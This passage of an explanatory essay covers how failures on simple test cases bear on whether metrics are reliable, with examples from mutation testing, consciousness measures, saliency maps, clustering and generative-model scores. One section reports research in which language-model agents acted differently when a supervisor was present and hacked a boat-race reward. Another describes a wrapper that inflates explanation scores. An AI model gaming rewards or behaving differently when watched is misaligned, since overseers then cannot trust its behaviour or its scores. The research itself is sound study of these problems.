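| 50% | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If reliable metrics fail a simple test as often as unreliable ones do, failing it is no evidence that a metric is unreliable. A metric can also fail the test and still probably be reliable if other evidence strongly supports it, such as close agreement with human judges on similar data.

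If a simple case is unrelated to the real data, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, when spam is rare, accuracy always gives a high score to a filter that flags nothing. It does so whether or not accuracy works in a mailbox where half the messages are spam, so the failure is not evidence about that mailbox. The ratio is high only if the simple case and the real data are linked, for instance by a shared difficulty or a shared cause. Without such a link, there is no reason to assume that reliable metrics fail the simple case only 10% of the time.

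The same reasoning applies to the four checks of purpose that all twelve metrics failed. Either none of the twelve is reliable, or reliable metrics fail these checks too. The results alone don't show which is true, and the four checks don't help in choosing among the twelve.

Several failures are much stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Ten independent failures with a likelihood ratio of 6 each would multiply the odds against a metric by 6^10, or about 60 million. If instead all ten checks depend on the same flaw, a metric fails either all of them or none. The first failure then makes the other nine certain, so the probability that the metric is reliable stays at 0.14.

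Most real sets of checks fall between these cases. Suppose that after one failure, each further check has a 90% chance of failing if the metric is reliable and a 95% chance if it is not. Nine more failures then multiply the odds that the metric is unreliable by (0.95/0.90)^9, or about 1.6, which lowers the probability that it is reliable from 0.14 to 0.09. It is therefore better to count separate causes of failure than failed checks. Several of the checks by Räisä and colleagues depend on how Euclidean distance behaves in many dimensions, so a metric's failures on those checks are not independent.

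### Simple and complex faults in software

Software testers have relied on a related inference since the 1970s. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests which uncover simple errors in a program are often good at uncovering much more complex ones, which they called the coupling effect. It is the basis of mutation testing, in which a tester makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many of these "mutants" the tests catch. The tester is judging the tests as one might judge a metric, on simple cases with a known answer.

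In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980), Budd, DeMillo and colleagues treated the coupling effect as an open question and answered it for some restricted kinds of program. One kind is the decision table, a set of rules that each trigger certain actions when some yes-or-no conditions have the required answers, and can ignore other conditions. The mutants are tables in which one rule requires a yes or a no for a condition it originally ignored. Budd and colleagues proved, under a few assumptions, that tests which catch all these mutants also catch every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions.

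The result can fail without one of its assumptions, that no two rules trigger the same actions. The counterexample has four conditions. The correct table triggers an action when conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer, and a wrong table triggers it when conditions 2 and 4 do. Eight tests catch every mutant of the correct table, but the wrong table passes all eight even though it uses completely different conditions.

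For ordinary programs, the coupling effect is a tendency whose strength has to be measured. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses a classification of 357 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs. A fault counts as coupled if a test that catches all the relevant mutants also catches the fault. Of the 357 faults, 262 (73%) are coupled, 32 would require stronger or new kinds of mutant, and 63 (18%) are not coupled to mutants at all. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) points out that mutants are only worth catching if they are coupled to real faults. Similarly, simple cases are only worth using to test a metric if failures on them are coupled to failures on real data.

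Faults in software can also cancel. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce) discusses fault masking, where one fault hides the effect of another on particular inputs. For example, one line might count one item too many and a later line one too few. *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications* (Okun, Black and Yesha) reports that faults seldom interfere in this way in specifications built from "and", "or" and "not". This finding is only weak evidence about metrics, because many metrics average over thousands of points, which gives errors more chances to cancel.

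The parallel has a more basic limit, because the coupling effect concerns tests that catch simple errors, while the argument about metrics concerns metrics that fail on simple cases. Even if 90% of the test suites that catch simple errors also catch complex ones, the same could be true of 90% of the suites that miss simple errors. Missing simple errors would then be no evidence that a suite misses complex ones.

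Computer scientist Daniel Jackson's small scope hypothesis is that most flaws in a design show up in at least one small example. Alloy, his tool for checking software designs, therefore searches all examples up to a chosen size instead of a selection. This approach can help with the decision tables because their four conditions allow only 16 inputs, and trying them all reveals eight on which the two tables disagree. The search would still miss a flaw that appears only in large examples.

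If the small scope hypothesis also holds for metrics, most unreliable metrics fail at least one simple case. This would support a high failure rate for unreliable metrics, like the 60% above, at least for a thorough set of checks, but it would not support a low rate for reliable ones. The rate for reliable ones is less of a problem in software, because a program that should work on every input is wrong if it fails on a small one. But a metric for patient records doesn't need to work on spheres inside spheres, so its failure there matters only if something links the spheres to the records.

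### Learning agents in simple worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) apply the inference to programs that learn by trial and error. They built small grid worlds, at most 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time and collects rewards. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is "also unlikely to behave safely in real-world, safety-critical environments", where testing is much harder.

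Each world has a visible reward, which the agent tries to maximise, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. In some worlds the two differ, so the reward is a metric with a known flaw. One such world rewards the agent for reaching a goal quickly, and a box stands in the way. The agent should take a longer route that lets it move the box back later, but only the hidden score penalises getting the box stuck. In other worlds the reward and the hidden score are the same, and the agent must do well when conditions change. For example, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test moves the bridge by one cell.

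Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both earned high rewards while ignoring whether they could move the box back. When the bridge moved, both did badly and sometimes ran straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues had expected the failures in worlds with a flawed reward, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for handling such problems. Making the world more complicated would not add that mechanism, which is a reason to expect those failures there too.

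Some failures should fade as agents improve. An agent that copes better with a moved bridge earns more reward, so training encourages that skill. But if the reward itself is wrong, training gives the agent no incentive to correct it. A failure caused by lack of skill is therefore weaker evidence that more capable agents will fail than one caused by a flawed reward.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) partly test this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They ran four language models from 2025 in text versions of the worlds, without training them on the task or telling them its goal. When the reward matched the designers' aim, the models often did well. On an island where the agent must reach a goal without touching the water, all four scored between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the paper's estimated maximum of about 45. But in a world that punishes a dangerous shortcut only when a supervisor is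 present, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, when about 40 was possible for both.

The split is not perfect. All four models still did badly in the lava world, where GPT-5-mini sometimes misjudged its position and walked into the lava. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also succeeded in a world with a flawed reward, the boat race, where an agent should complete laps but can collect rewards by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. It completed laps and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure, while GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over the arrow.

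The related model Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 in the boat race, and 22.0 once Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. They stress that this is still well below the score of the Thinking model, which had no such instruction, and conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. But the 31-point rise suggests that much of the Instruct model's failure came from not knowing the task. That part might not recur in a real job, where people usually tell the agent what they want.

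## When is a failed simple test not a reason to reject the metric?

A failed test counts against a metric only if the test is sound and covers something the user cares about. Defenders of a metric can therefore object that the pass mark was too strict, that the expected answer was wrong, that something other than the metric caused the failure, or that no metric could have passed. They can also admit the flaw and keep using the metric where the flaw does little harm.

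### The pass mark may be too strict

Salvy and colleagues ran their own metrics, Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, through the checks by Räisä and colleagues and disputed several of the failures. Clipped Coverage measures diversity by counting, for each real point, up to *k* generated points in its nearest-neighbour ball. A correction then makes the score fall in proportion to the share of bad samples. A score of 0.8 means that the generated data cover the real data as well as a set with 80% good samples and 20% bad ones.

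When the real and generated data follow the same normal distribution, the check of bounds requires a score within 0.05 of 1. In 64 dimensions, Clipped Coverage failed with a score of 0.947. It failed another check with a score of 0.941, also with identical distributions. On the metric's own scale, 0.947 corresponds to 5.3% bad samples, and the check allows 5%. Hardly any user would make a different decision because of a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Clipped Coverage also can't exceed 1, so random variation can lower a perfect generator's average score, with no scores above 1 to offset the low ones.

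Near misses also make verdicts unstable. Seven verdicts on older metrics changed with the random seed, and at least one of those changes has practical consequences. Integrated β-recall was the only diversity metric to pass the check with a ball inside a ring, and Räisä and colleagues recommend it for data with complex shapes, but it failed when Salvy and colleagues reran the check.

Another objection is about what it means to cover a distribution. In one check, the real data have five clusters and the generated data have between one and ten, the first five of which match the real ones. Both data sets always contain 1,000 points. Räisä and colleagues require the diversity score to stay high as the generator adds invented clusters, because the generated data still cover all the real ones. But with ten clusters, each real cluster of about 200 points contains only about 100 generated points.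 The other half of the generated points are in invented clusters and don't help cover the real data, so Clipped Coverage should drop to about 0.5, which the check counts as a failure.

Salvy and colleagues argue that the drop is correct, because their metric is meant to reflect how common each kind of data is. Räisä and colleagues accept both views of diversity in some of their other checks, so the objection seems fair. Which view is better depends on the use. To check whether a generator has lost a type of patient, it is enough to see that it still produces some. But if half of 1,000 generated rows describe patients who could not exist, that is a problem for anyone training a model on them.

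Räisä and colleagues expected objections to individual checks, but they consider it very unlikely that so many checks are flawed or irrelevant that a metric would otherwise pass nearly all of them. The results for Clipped Coverage support them. Even if they conceded every point above, Clipped Coverage would pass only 8 of the 14 checks of purpose, up from 7, and 9 of the 13 checks of bounds, up from 6. It would still fail the checks of purpose with two spheres, overlapping cubes, different widths, one wrong column and rounded values.

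Salvy and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they are defending their own metric. Two of the three researchers who created the checks had a similar interest, having helped to design integrated α-precision and β-recall. They still published results showing that both metrics fail more than half of the checks of purpose.

### People may dispute the right answer

It is harder to settle what score a simple case should get when nobody can observe the target property independently. Consciousness is an extreme example. In his integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposes to measure it with a quantity called Φ (phi), roughly the information in a system that cannot be located in its separate parts. According to the theory, a system with a larger Φ is more conscious.

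In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, objected that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. The theory has used several definitions, and his version works as follows. Divide the variables of a system into two parts, A and B. Hold the current state of B fixed, choose the state of A at random, and measure in bits how much the next state of B varies. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Then

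Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

Φ for the whole system is Φ(A, B) for the division into A and B that minimizes Φ(A, B) divided by the number of variables in the smaller part. A system therefore has a large Φ only if every way of dividing it in two would sever a lot of influence between the parts.

For example, let *a* and *b* be whole numbers from 0 to 6. At each step, *a* becomes *a* + *b* and *b* becomes *a* + 2*b*, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. With *b* fixed and *a* random, *a* + 2*b* is equally likely to be any of the seven numbers, so its entropy is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. The same is true of *a* + *b* with *a* fixed and *b* random. Φ is therefore about 5.6 bits, the most information two such variables can hold.

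Aaronson's example does the same kind of arithmetic with *n* variables. In its original form, every way of dividing the system gives the same ratio, so the definition doesn't determine Φ. He broke the tie by making half of the outputs copies of the other half, which makes Φ equal to half of the system's total information. He points out that this change produced the high score even though it made the variables less integrated in any ordinary sense. With *n* around 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain, although the system would still only be doing the kind of arithmetic that CD and DVD players use to correct errors.

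Tononi answered in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepts the result and goes further, saying that even a plain square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. By Aaronson's estimate, a grid of *n* gates has a Φ of about √*n*, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. A single line of XOR gates would have a very small Φ, however long it was.

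Tononi argues that we should judge by facts rather than common sense, which has often been wrong, for example about the Sun going round the Earth. He points to the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, but removing the cortex eliminates it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, treat this contrast as a basic fact that needs explaining. The theory's explanation is that the modules of the cerebellum have no direct connections to their neighbours, which suggests a low Φ.

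Aaronson replies that some cases are part of what a word means. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, people replace the thermometer. In his view, part of what "conscious" means is that awake humans are conscious and that walls and error-correcting codes are not. He leaves fetuses, fish and coma patients as hard cases for a theory to decide.

He also finds Tononi's use of evidence inconsistent. Patients who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, but this doesn't rule out that the cerebellum had a consciousness of its own. Most people dismiss that idea as implausible, and they find a conscious grid implausible too. If Tononi counts the cerebellum as evidence for the theory, he should count the grid as evidence against it. One reader defended Tononi, arguing that the theory also predicts which parts of the brain contribute to the consciousness that people can report.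 The cerebellum does support that narrower prediction, but a prediction about human brains gives little reason to believe that grids are conscious.

Another reader, Adam McKenty, found a weakness in the comparison with thermometers. People can feel heat in many things, but they experience consciousness directly only in themselves. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no plug. Intuitions about grids may be unreliable for the same reason. Aaronson agreed but said his argument was about observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence.

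If the theory implies that large grids are conscious, it can't be more probable than the claim that they are. Someone who gives that claim a 1% chance can give the theory at most 1%, but someone with enough independent evidence to give the theory a 60% chance must give the claim at least 60%. The intuition that grids aren't conscious should therefore lead us to reject the theory's measure only if the intuition is better supported than the measure.

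IIT has little independent support. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, points out that nobody has a separate consciousness meter to check its predictions against. Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, describes the theory as a simple and elegant link between consciousness and the physical world, but elegance is weak evidence that a measure is right. The intuition that grids are not conscious is therefore a serious objection, although it is less certain than the judgment that a spam filter fails if it never flags anything. Such a filter detects no spam by definition, whereas people who use the word "conscious" correctly can still disagree about grids.

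Even if the objection succeeds and Φ does not measure consciousness, it may be useful for something else. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) concludes that Φ measures how effectively a network transfers information across the whole system, and that it is a mistake to equate this with consciousness, as the theory does. Aaronson himself allows that high integration might be a decent rule of thumb for finding the brain regions involved in consciousness.

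### Something else may have caused the failure

A saliency map gives each pixel of a picture a score meant to measure its influence on an image classifier's answer. Nobody knows the correct map for a photograph, but a map that explains a trained classifier should change if the classifier loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradients, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces sharper maps, failed because its maps changed little when the layers near the output became random.

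Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this test is confounded. A saliency map depends on both the picture and the network, so two maps can look alike because of the picture. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some failures may be due to the original tasks rather than the methods.

A correct map can fail a test that requires the maps for trained and random weights to look very different. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, and the map shows these products. The map then shows exactly how the classifier reached its output. If the input is a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a brightness of 0, so their products are 0 whatever the weights are. If 80% of the picture is black, the two maps agree exactly on those pixels, and both show the shape of the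 digit. The test would reject the method even though both maps are correct.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two more problems with the test. Maps of pure noise do very well on it, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. The test also randomizes layers starting from the output, so the layers closest to the picture keep their trained parameters until late in the test. Parts of those layers that respond strongly to the picture will probably still have a strong effect on the output when the layers above them are random. A correct map should therefore keep some of its original shape, and the method whose map changes most isn't necessarily the best.

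These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they don't show that guided backpropagation explains a network's decisions. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) concluded from a mathematical analysis that the method partly reconstructs the input picture, which has little to do with the network's decision. Their analysis doesn't depend on comparing maps before and after randomisation, so the confounding doesn't affect it. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) have since revised the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions checks whether the maps become more complex once the whole network is random, which avoids comparing the maps directly.

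### The requirements may contradict each other

If no metric can meet a set of requirements, failing one of them says little about a metric's quality. Jon Kleinberg (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* that this can happen with requirements that each look reasonable. Clustering means sorting points into groups according to the distances between them. Kleinberg considered three requirements for a rule that does this:

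- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

No rule can meet all three. Richness requires the rule to put every point in its own group for some set of distances, and all the points in one group for another set. If we multiply the second set by a large enough number, every distance in it becomes greater than the corresponding distance in the first set. Scale invariance requires the rule to still put all the points in one group. But increasing every distance in the first set can also produce these new distances. All the distances in the first set are between groups, so consistency requires the rule to keep every point in its own group, which contradicts the single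 group required by scale invariance.

Any two of the three requirements can be met together, so the user has to decide which one to give up. Some rules that always produce exactly five groups fail richness but meet the other two requirements, and someone who wants five groups doesn't need richness.

Ben-David and Ackerman (2008) replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the contradiction comes from applying these requirements to rules that choose a grouping. They instead applied the requirements to metrics that score groupings. Consistency then means that a grouping's score must not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart. Another grouping's score may rise more and overtake it, which removes the contradiction.

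The Dunn index, a long-established metric for clustering, illustrates the difference. It divides the smallest distance between points in different groups by the largest distance between points in the same group. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, C and D are 1.5 apart, and all other distances are 2. The two pairs then move apart until the other distances are 20.

| Grouping | Dunn index before | Dunn index after |
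|---|---|---|
| A with B, C alone, D alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A with B, C with D | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Before the move, the best grouping keeps C and D apart. Afterwards, grouping them together makes sense because they are now far closer to each other than to anything else. Kleinberg's version of consistency forbids this change. Ben-David and Ackerman's version allows it because the score of the original grouping has not fallen. The Dunn index also meets the other two requirements if we exclude the trivial groupings in which all points are together or each is alone.

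Twelve metrics of generated data fail the same four checks of purpose, which shows that the checks are hard but not that they are impossible. A metric could clearly pass the check with one wrong column in principle, because the fault is visible in that column alone. Räisä and colleagues suggest that future metrics will have to go beyond Euclidean distance, for instance by using the topology of the data.

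### A flawed metric may be good enough

Most research papers compare several models to find the best one, while a hospital has to know whether a particular model is good enough to use. Räisä and colleagues call these relative and absolute evaluation. In a difficult setting, even the best of several generators may be poor.

A flawed metric can still rank models correctly if its error is about the same for all of them, just as bathroom scales that add two kilos to everyone still show who is heaviest. But the error often differs between models. Salvy and colleagues scored 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table shows seven of them.

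| Generator | Density | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|
| RESFLOW | 2.47 | 0.00 |
| ACGAN-Mod | 2.28 | 0.01 |
| WGAN-GP | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| NVAE | 1.59 | 0.00 |
| LOGAN | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| LSGM-ODE | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| PFGM++ | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The five generators with the highest density are also the five with the lowest Clipped Density, which limits the size of each ball and caps each sample's score. Clipped Density matches human judgement better than density does. On this data set, its correlation with how often people mistake generated pictures for real ones is more than 0.8.

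Density can give a high score to a generator whose samples fall far from most real pictures, because those samples can still land in the huge balls around unusual real pictures, such as a horse that seems to have only two legs. For RESFLOW, 434 of the 50,000 balls around real pictures contain more than 100 generated points each. These balls make up less than 1% of the total but contribute over 90% of the density score. Density had passed the check of purpose with an outlier, but that check adds only one outlier, and CIFAR-10 has many.

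Salvy and colleagues also claim that their own scores are meaningful in absolute terms. A generator of chest X-rays scored 0.06 on Clipped Density and 0.03 on Clipped Coverage, and they conclude that it isn't fit for use. To support the scale, they replaced more and more pictures with random noise and found that both scores fell in proportion. This shows that the scale works for one very crude fault. Most generators make subtler mistakes, and a score of 0.4 means only that the set scores as well as a mixture with 60% noise, not that 60% of its pictures are bad. The scores' agreement with human judges supports the ranking of generators more than the absolute values, and Salvy and colleagues found no significant correlation for a collection of faces. Clipped Density also fails 5 of the 13 checks of bounds, which test whether scores are near 0 or 1 when they should be.

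Another option is to use a metric only where its known failures don't matter. Räisä and colleagues provide a checklist for this purpose.

| Question about the evaluation | Advice if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it ask whether a model is good in absolute terms? | No current metric is suitable |
| Does the number of data points depend on choices made in preparing the data? | Investigate how the scores change with the number of points |
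| Is it important to detect lost, merged or invented clusters? | Prefer improved precision and probabilistic precision and recall |
| Is robustness to outliers important? | Avoid improved precision, improved recall and symmetric precision |
| Is it important to find a difference in one dimension among many? | No current metric is suitable |
| Is it important to tell continuous from rounded values? | No current metric is suitable |
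| Is it important to distinguish surfaces that lie close together, as with the two spheres? | Prefer symmetric precision and recall and integrated α-precision |
| Is it important to distinguish complex shapes, possibly with one around the other? | Avoid precision cover, and prefer integrated β-recall for diversity |

If several metrics remain, Räisä and colleagues suggest computing all of them to see whether they lead to the same conclusion, but often few remain. The checklist leaves the two probabilistic metrics for someone who cares about both clusters and outliers. If the concern is clusters and surfaces that lie close together, no metric is on both lists of preferred metrics.

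The checklist's reliability depends on the checks it is based on. Its advice on outliers does not warn about the density metric, which outliers in CIFAR-10 distorted badly. Its preference for integrated β-recall depends on the metric passing a test that it did not pass again in the rerun.

Räisä and colleagues also worry that reviewers might reject every new metric that fails any check, which could hold back useful ideas. They ask only that users know a metric's flaws and how these could affect their own work. Sometimes a separate check can detect problems the metric misses. For example, a hospital can compare the real and generated values in each column of its table, which would reveal a badly wrong column but not a wrong relationship between columns.

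## What happens when a metric with a known flaw is optimised?

A hospital that knows its metric's flaws may still use it to choose between two or three generators. Training a generator for a high score, or picking the best of thousands by score, is riskier, because the search tends to find whatever the metric overrates. A simple case often shows which outputs a flawed metric overrates, and optimisation is likely to lead to those outputs.

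### The best score is infinitely far from the data

The Inception Score was once the standard score for image generators. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, still called it the most widely used metric of its kind. It relies on Inception, a neural network that gives a picture a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. The inventors of the score wanted each picture to show a clear object, so that the network is confident about its class, and they wanted the pictures together to cover many classes. Entropy measures uncertainty, and the score is

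Inception Score = exp(entropy of the average class probabilities − average entropy for a single picture).

The Inception Score runs from 1 to 1,000. A generator scores 1,000 if its image classifier is certain about every picture and all classes appear equally often. The formula does not compare the pictures with real ones.

Barratt and Sharma replace the pictures with single numbers. Half of the real numbers come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and half from one with mean 1, each with a variance of 2. The best possible classifier gives a number *x* a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) of belonging to the second class. This probability is 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 99.995% at 10. With two classes, the highest possible score is 2.

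| Generator | Score |
|---|---|
| The real distribution | 1.22 |
| Normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 20 | 1.53 |
| −5 or 5, equally often | 1.92 |
| Any number from −100 to 100, equally often | 1.97 |
| −10 or 10, equally often | 1.999 |
| Minus or plus infinity, equally often | 2 |

Real data get the worst score, while a generator that outputs only −10 and 10 gets an almost perfect one, even though both numbers are more than six standard deviations from either mean and so practically impossible in real data. Moving a sample away from 0 always makes the classifier more confident, and nothing in the formula counteracts this. The formula also ignores variety within a class, so a generator needs only one output per class to score well.

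The same thing happened with pictures. Barratt and Sharma started from random noise and repeatedly made tiny changes to the pixels to make the network more confident of a chosen class, using the next class for each new picture. The results scored 986 out of 1,000. When they started from the output of an existing generator, the altered pictures scored 900 but looked no more natural than before. Real photographs from ImageNet, the collection Inception was trained on, scored between 63 and 66, and the best published generators scored around 10.

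The example with numbers correctly predicts that optimisation will increase the network's confidence without making the data more realistic, but not how it will do so. In that example, the numbers that score best are infinitely far from the data, whereas slight changes to the pictures were enough to increase the network's confidence.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which later replaced the Inception Score, compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. For single numbers, it is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The real numbers in the example have mean 0 and standard deviation √3, or about 1.73. The generator that outputs −10 and 10 therefore gets (10 − 1.73)², or about 68, while the real distribution gets 0. FID no longer favours impossible numbers, but in this example it also gives 0 to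 a generator that outputs only two values, −1.73 and 1.73.

### When real data come third

Before the Inception Score, researchers often used Parzen window estimates to approximate a model's log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to new real images. They could not compute this density directly for many generators, so they drew samples from the generator, usually 10,000, placed a small bell-shaped bump on each one, and measured the height of the resulting surface at those images.

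*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) compares these estimates for models of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The scores are in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

| Source of the samples | Parzen window estimate |
|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | 225 |
| The true distribution | 243 |
| Moment-matching network with an autoencoder | 282 |
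| k-means centroids | 313 |

The winner is hardly a model, since it only picks at random from a fixed list of 10,000 images. Theis and colleagues made the list with k-means, a standard clustering method, and each image in it is a centroid, the average of a group of similar training images. The generator's true log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to any image outside the list.

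Averages of training images probably do well because they are closer to new images than individual training images are. Suppose that, in images of one kind, each pixel varies independently around a common mean with a variance of 1. The squared distance between a test image and a training image then averages 2 per pixel, while the squared distance between a test image and the average of five training images averages only 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. Optimising this metric would therefore tend to produce smoothed-out digits.

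A sanity check exposes the flaw by scoring real data and seeing whether anything else scores better. Decision theorists call a metric that fails this check improper. Theis and colleagues advised against Parzen windows for almost all purposes, and by 2018 the Inception Score was the most widely used alternative for images. But it fails the same check. Noise altered to suit the network scores 986, while real photographs score about 64.

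Log-likelihood passes, because no model can score higher on average than the true distribution. It can still be a poor guide to sample quality. Theis and colleagues consider a model that samples from an excellent model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Its density at any image is at least 1% of the excellent model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That gap is small, since the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even on small photographs. A team that optimises log-likelihood could therefore get a near-perfect score from a model that produces almost nothing but noise.

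### Four ways for a metric and its goal to separate

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Simple tests detect some of these much better than others.

In the regressional mechanism, choosing candidates for their high scores also selects for error in the metric. If the score is the goal plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. The effect is fairly mild, because the candidate with the highest score in this example is still expected to be the best. One simple case reveals little about the typical size of the errors, which has to be estimated from many cases with known answers.

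In the extremal mechanism, optimisation leads to a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Simple tests are most useful for this mechanism because testers can construct an extreme input themselves, such as the generator that outputs plus and minus infinity, instead of waiting for an optimiser to find one.

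Causal effects arise when acting on the metric changes its relationship to the goal. Building many windmills can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model that justified building them. Similarly, training pupils in exam technique may make their results on two different tests agree less closely. Because scoring a fixed data set can't reveal this, testers need to change something that might affect the score while holding the goal fixed. This works only if they think of the right change.

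The adversarial mechanism involves someone else with different aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A simple test might have shown that a farmed cobra earns the same reward as a wild one, but it could not have shown whether anyone would farm cobras or what other tricks people would find.

### Better scores for the same explanations

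Some language classifiers come with explanations, which list the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to the classifier's answer. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) found a way to inflate two common scores for these explanations without changing the answers or explanations on ordinary test inputs.

One of the scores, comprehensiveness, measures how much the classifier's confidence in its answer drops when the explanation's words are removed from the text. If a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, but 40% confident without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. A large drop is meant to show that the explanation contains the important words.

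A text with missing words looks different from an ordinary one, and Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to recognise the difference. This model passes ordinary texts to the original classifier. If it detects that the explanation's words are missing, it sets the confidence in the original answer to 0. In the example, this raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value.

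The table shows the results for film reviews. The first three rows are established methods for choosing the words.

| Method for choosing the words | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how good its answers are, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random words with the wrapper beat every established method without it. On two of the other four data sets, the wrapper affected some answers and the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points.

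Two classifiers that give the same answers and explanations for every ordinary text should get the same score. Comprehensiveness fails this sanity check because it also depends on how a classifier treats texts with words removed, which no user would submit. The check is easy to state in hindsight, but a tester who tried only honest methods would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Without the wrapper, random words scored lowest on film reviews, as they should, so the metric may still be informative when nobody is gaming it.

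A metric can also pass the simple test it was designed for and still be vulnerable to a slightly more complicated trick. EVAL-X is meant to catch explanations that work as a code, for instance by highlighting a full stop whenever the answer is "positive" and a comma whenever it is "negative". It uses a separate model, trained on texts with randomly hidden words, to predict the correct label from the explanation alone. A comma provides almost no evidence about the label, so the model's accuracy should drop sharply when the explanations are a code.

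Hsia and colleagues built a code from ordinary words. For each review, they picked the words most typical of the classifier's answer, using no other information about how the classifier reached it. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. The separate model's accuracy was only about 62% with one word, 84% with ten and 92% with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues count a code as detected if accuracy drops by more than ten points, so EVAL-X detects the one-word code but not the two longer ones.

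EVAL-X fails here to detect explanations that merely encode the answer, although its inventors claimed it could. A defender could still argue that the high scores are correct, because these words are good evidence for the label and EVAL-X is meant more to justify labels than to explain classifiers.

### How much optimisation is safe

A flaw does no harm if optimisation never reaches it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The metric is 0.6 times an output's quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature.

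| Output | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output is the worst but has the highest score. Suppose a model produces it once in 100 attempts, with the remaining attempts split equally between the other two. The correlation between metric and quality is then 0.94, which looks excellent. Now suppose a user generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

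| Number of outputs to choose from | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 |

A little optimisation helps because it favours the first output over the second. With more outputs to choose from, the third is increasingly likely to be among them, and when it is, it is always chosen. If the third output occurred only once in a million, a set of 100 would almost never include it. Scoring the third output on its own reveals the flaw, but not how often it would matter. To work that out, the user has to know how rare the output is and how many outputs the optimiser will search.

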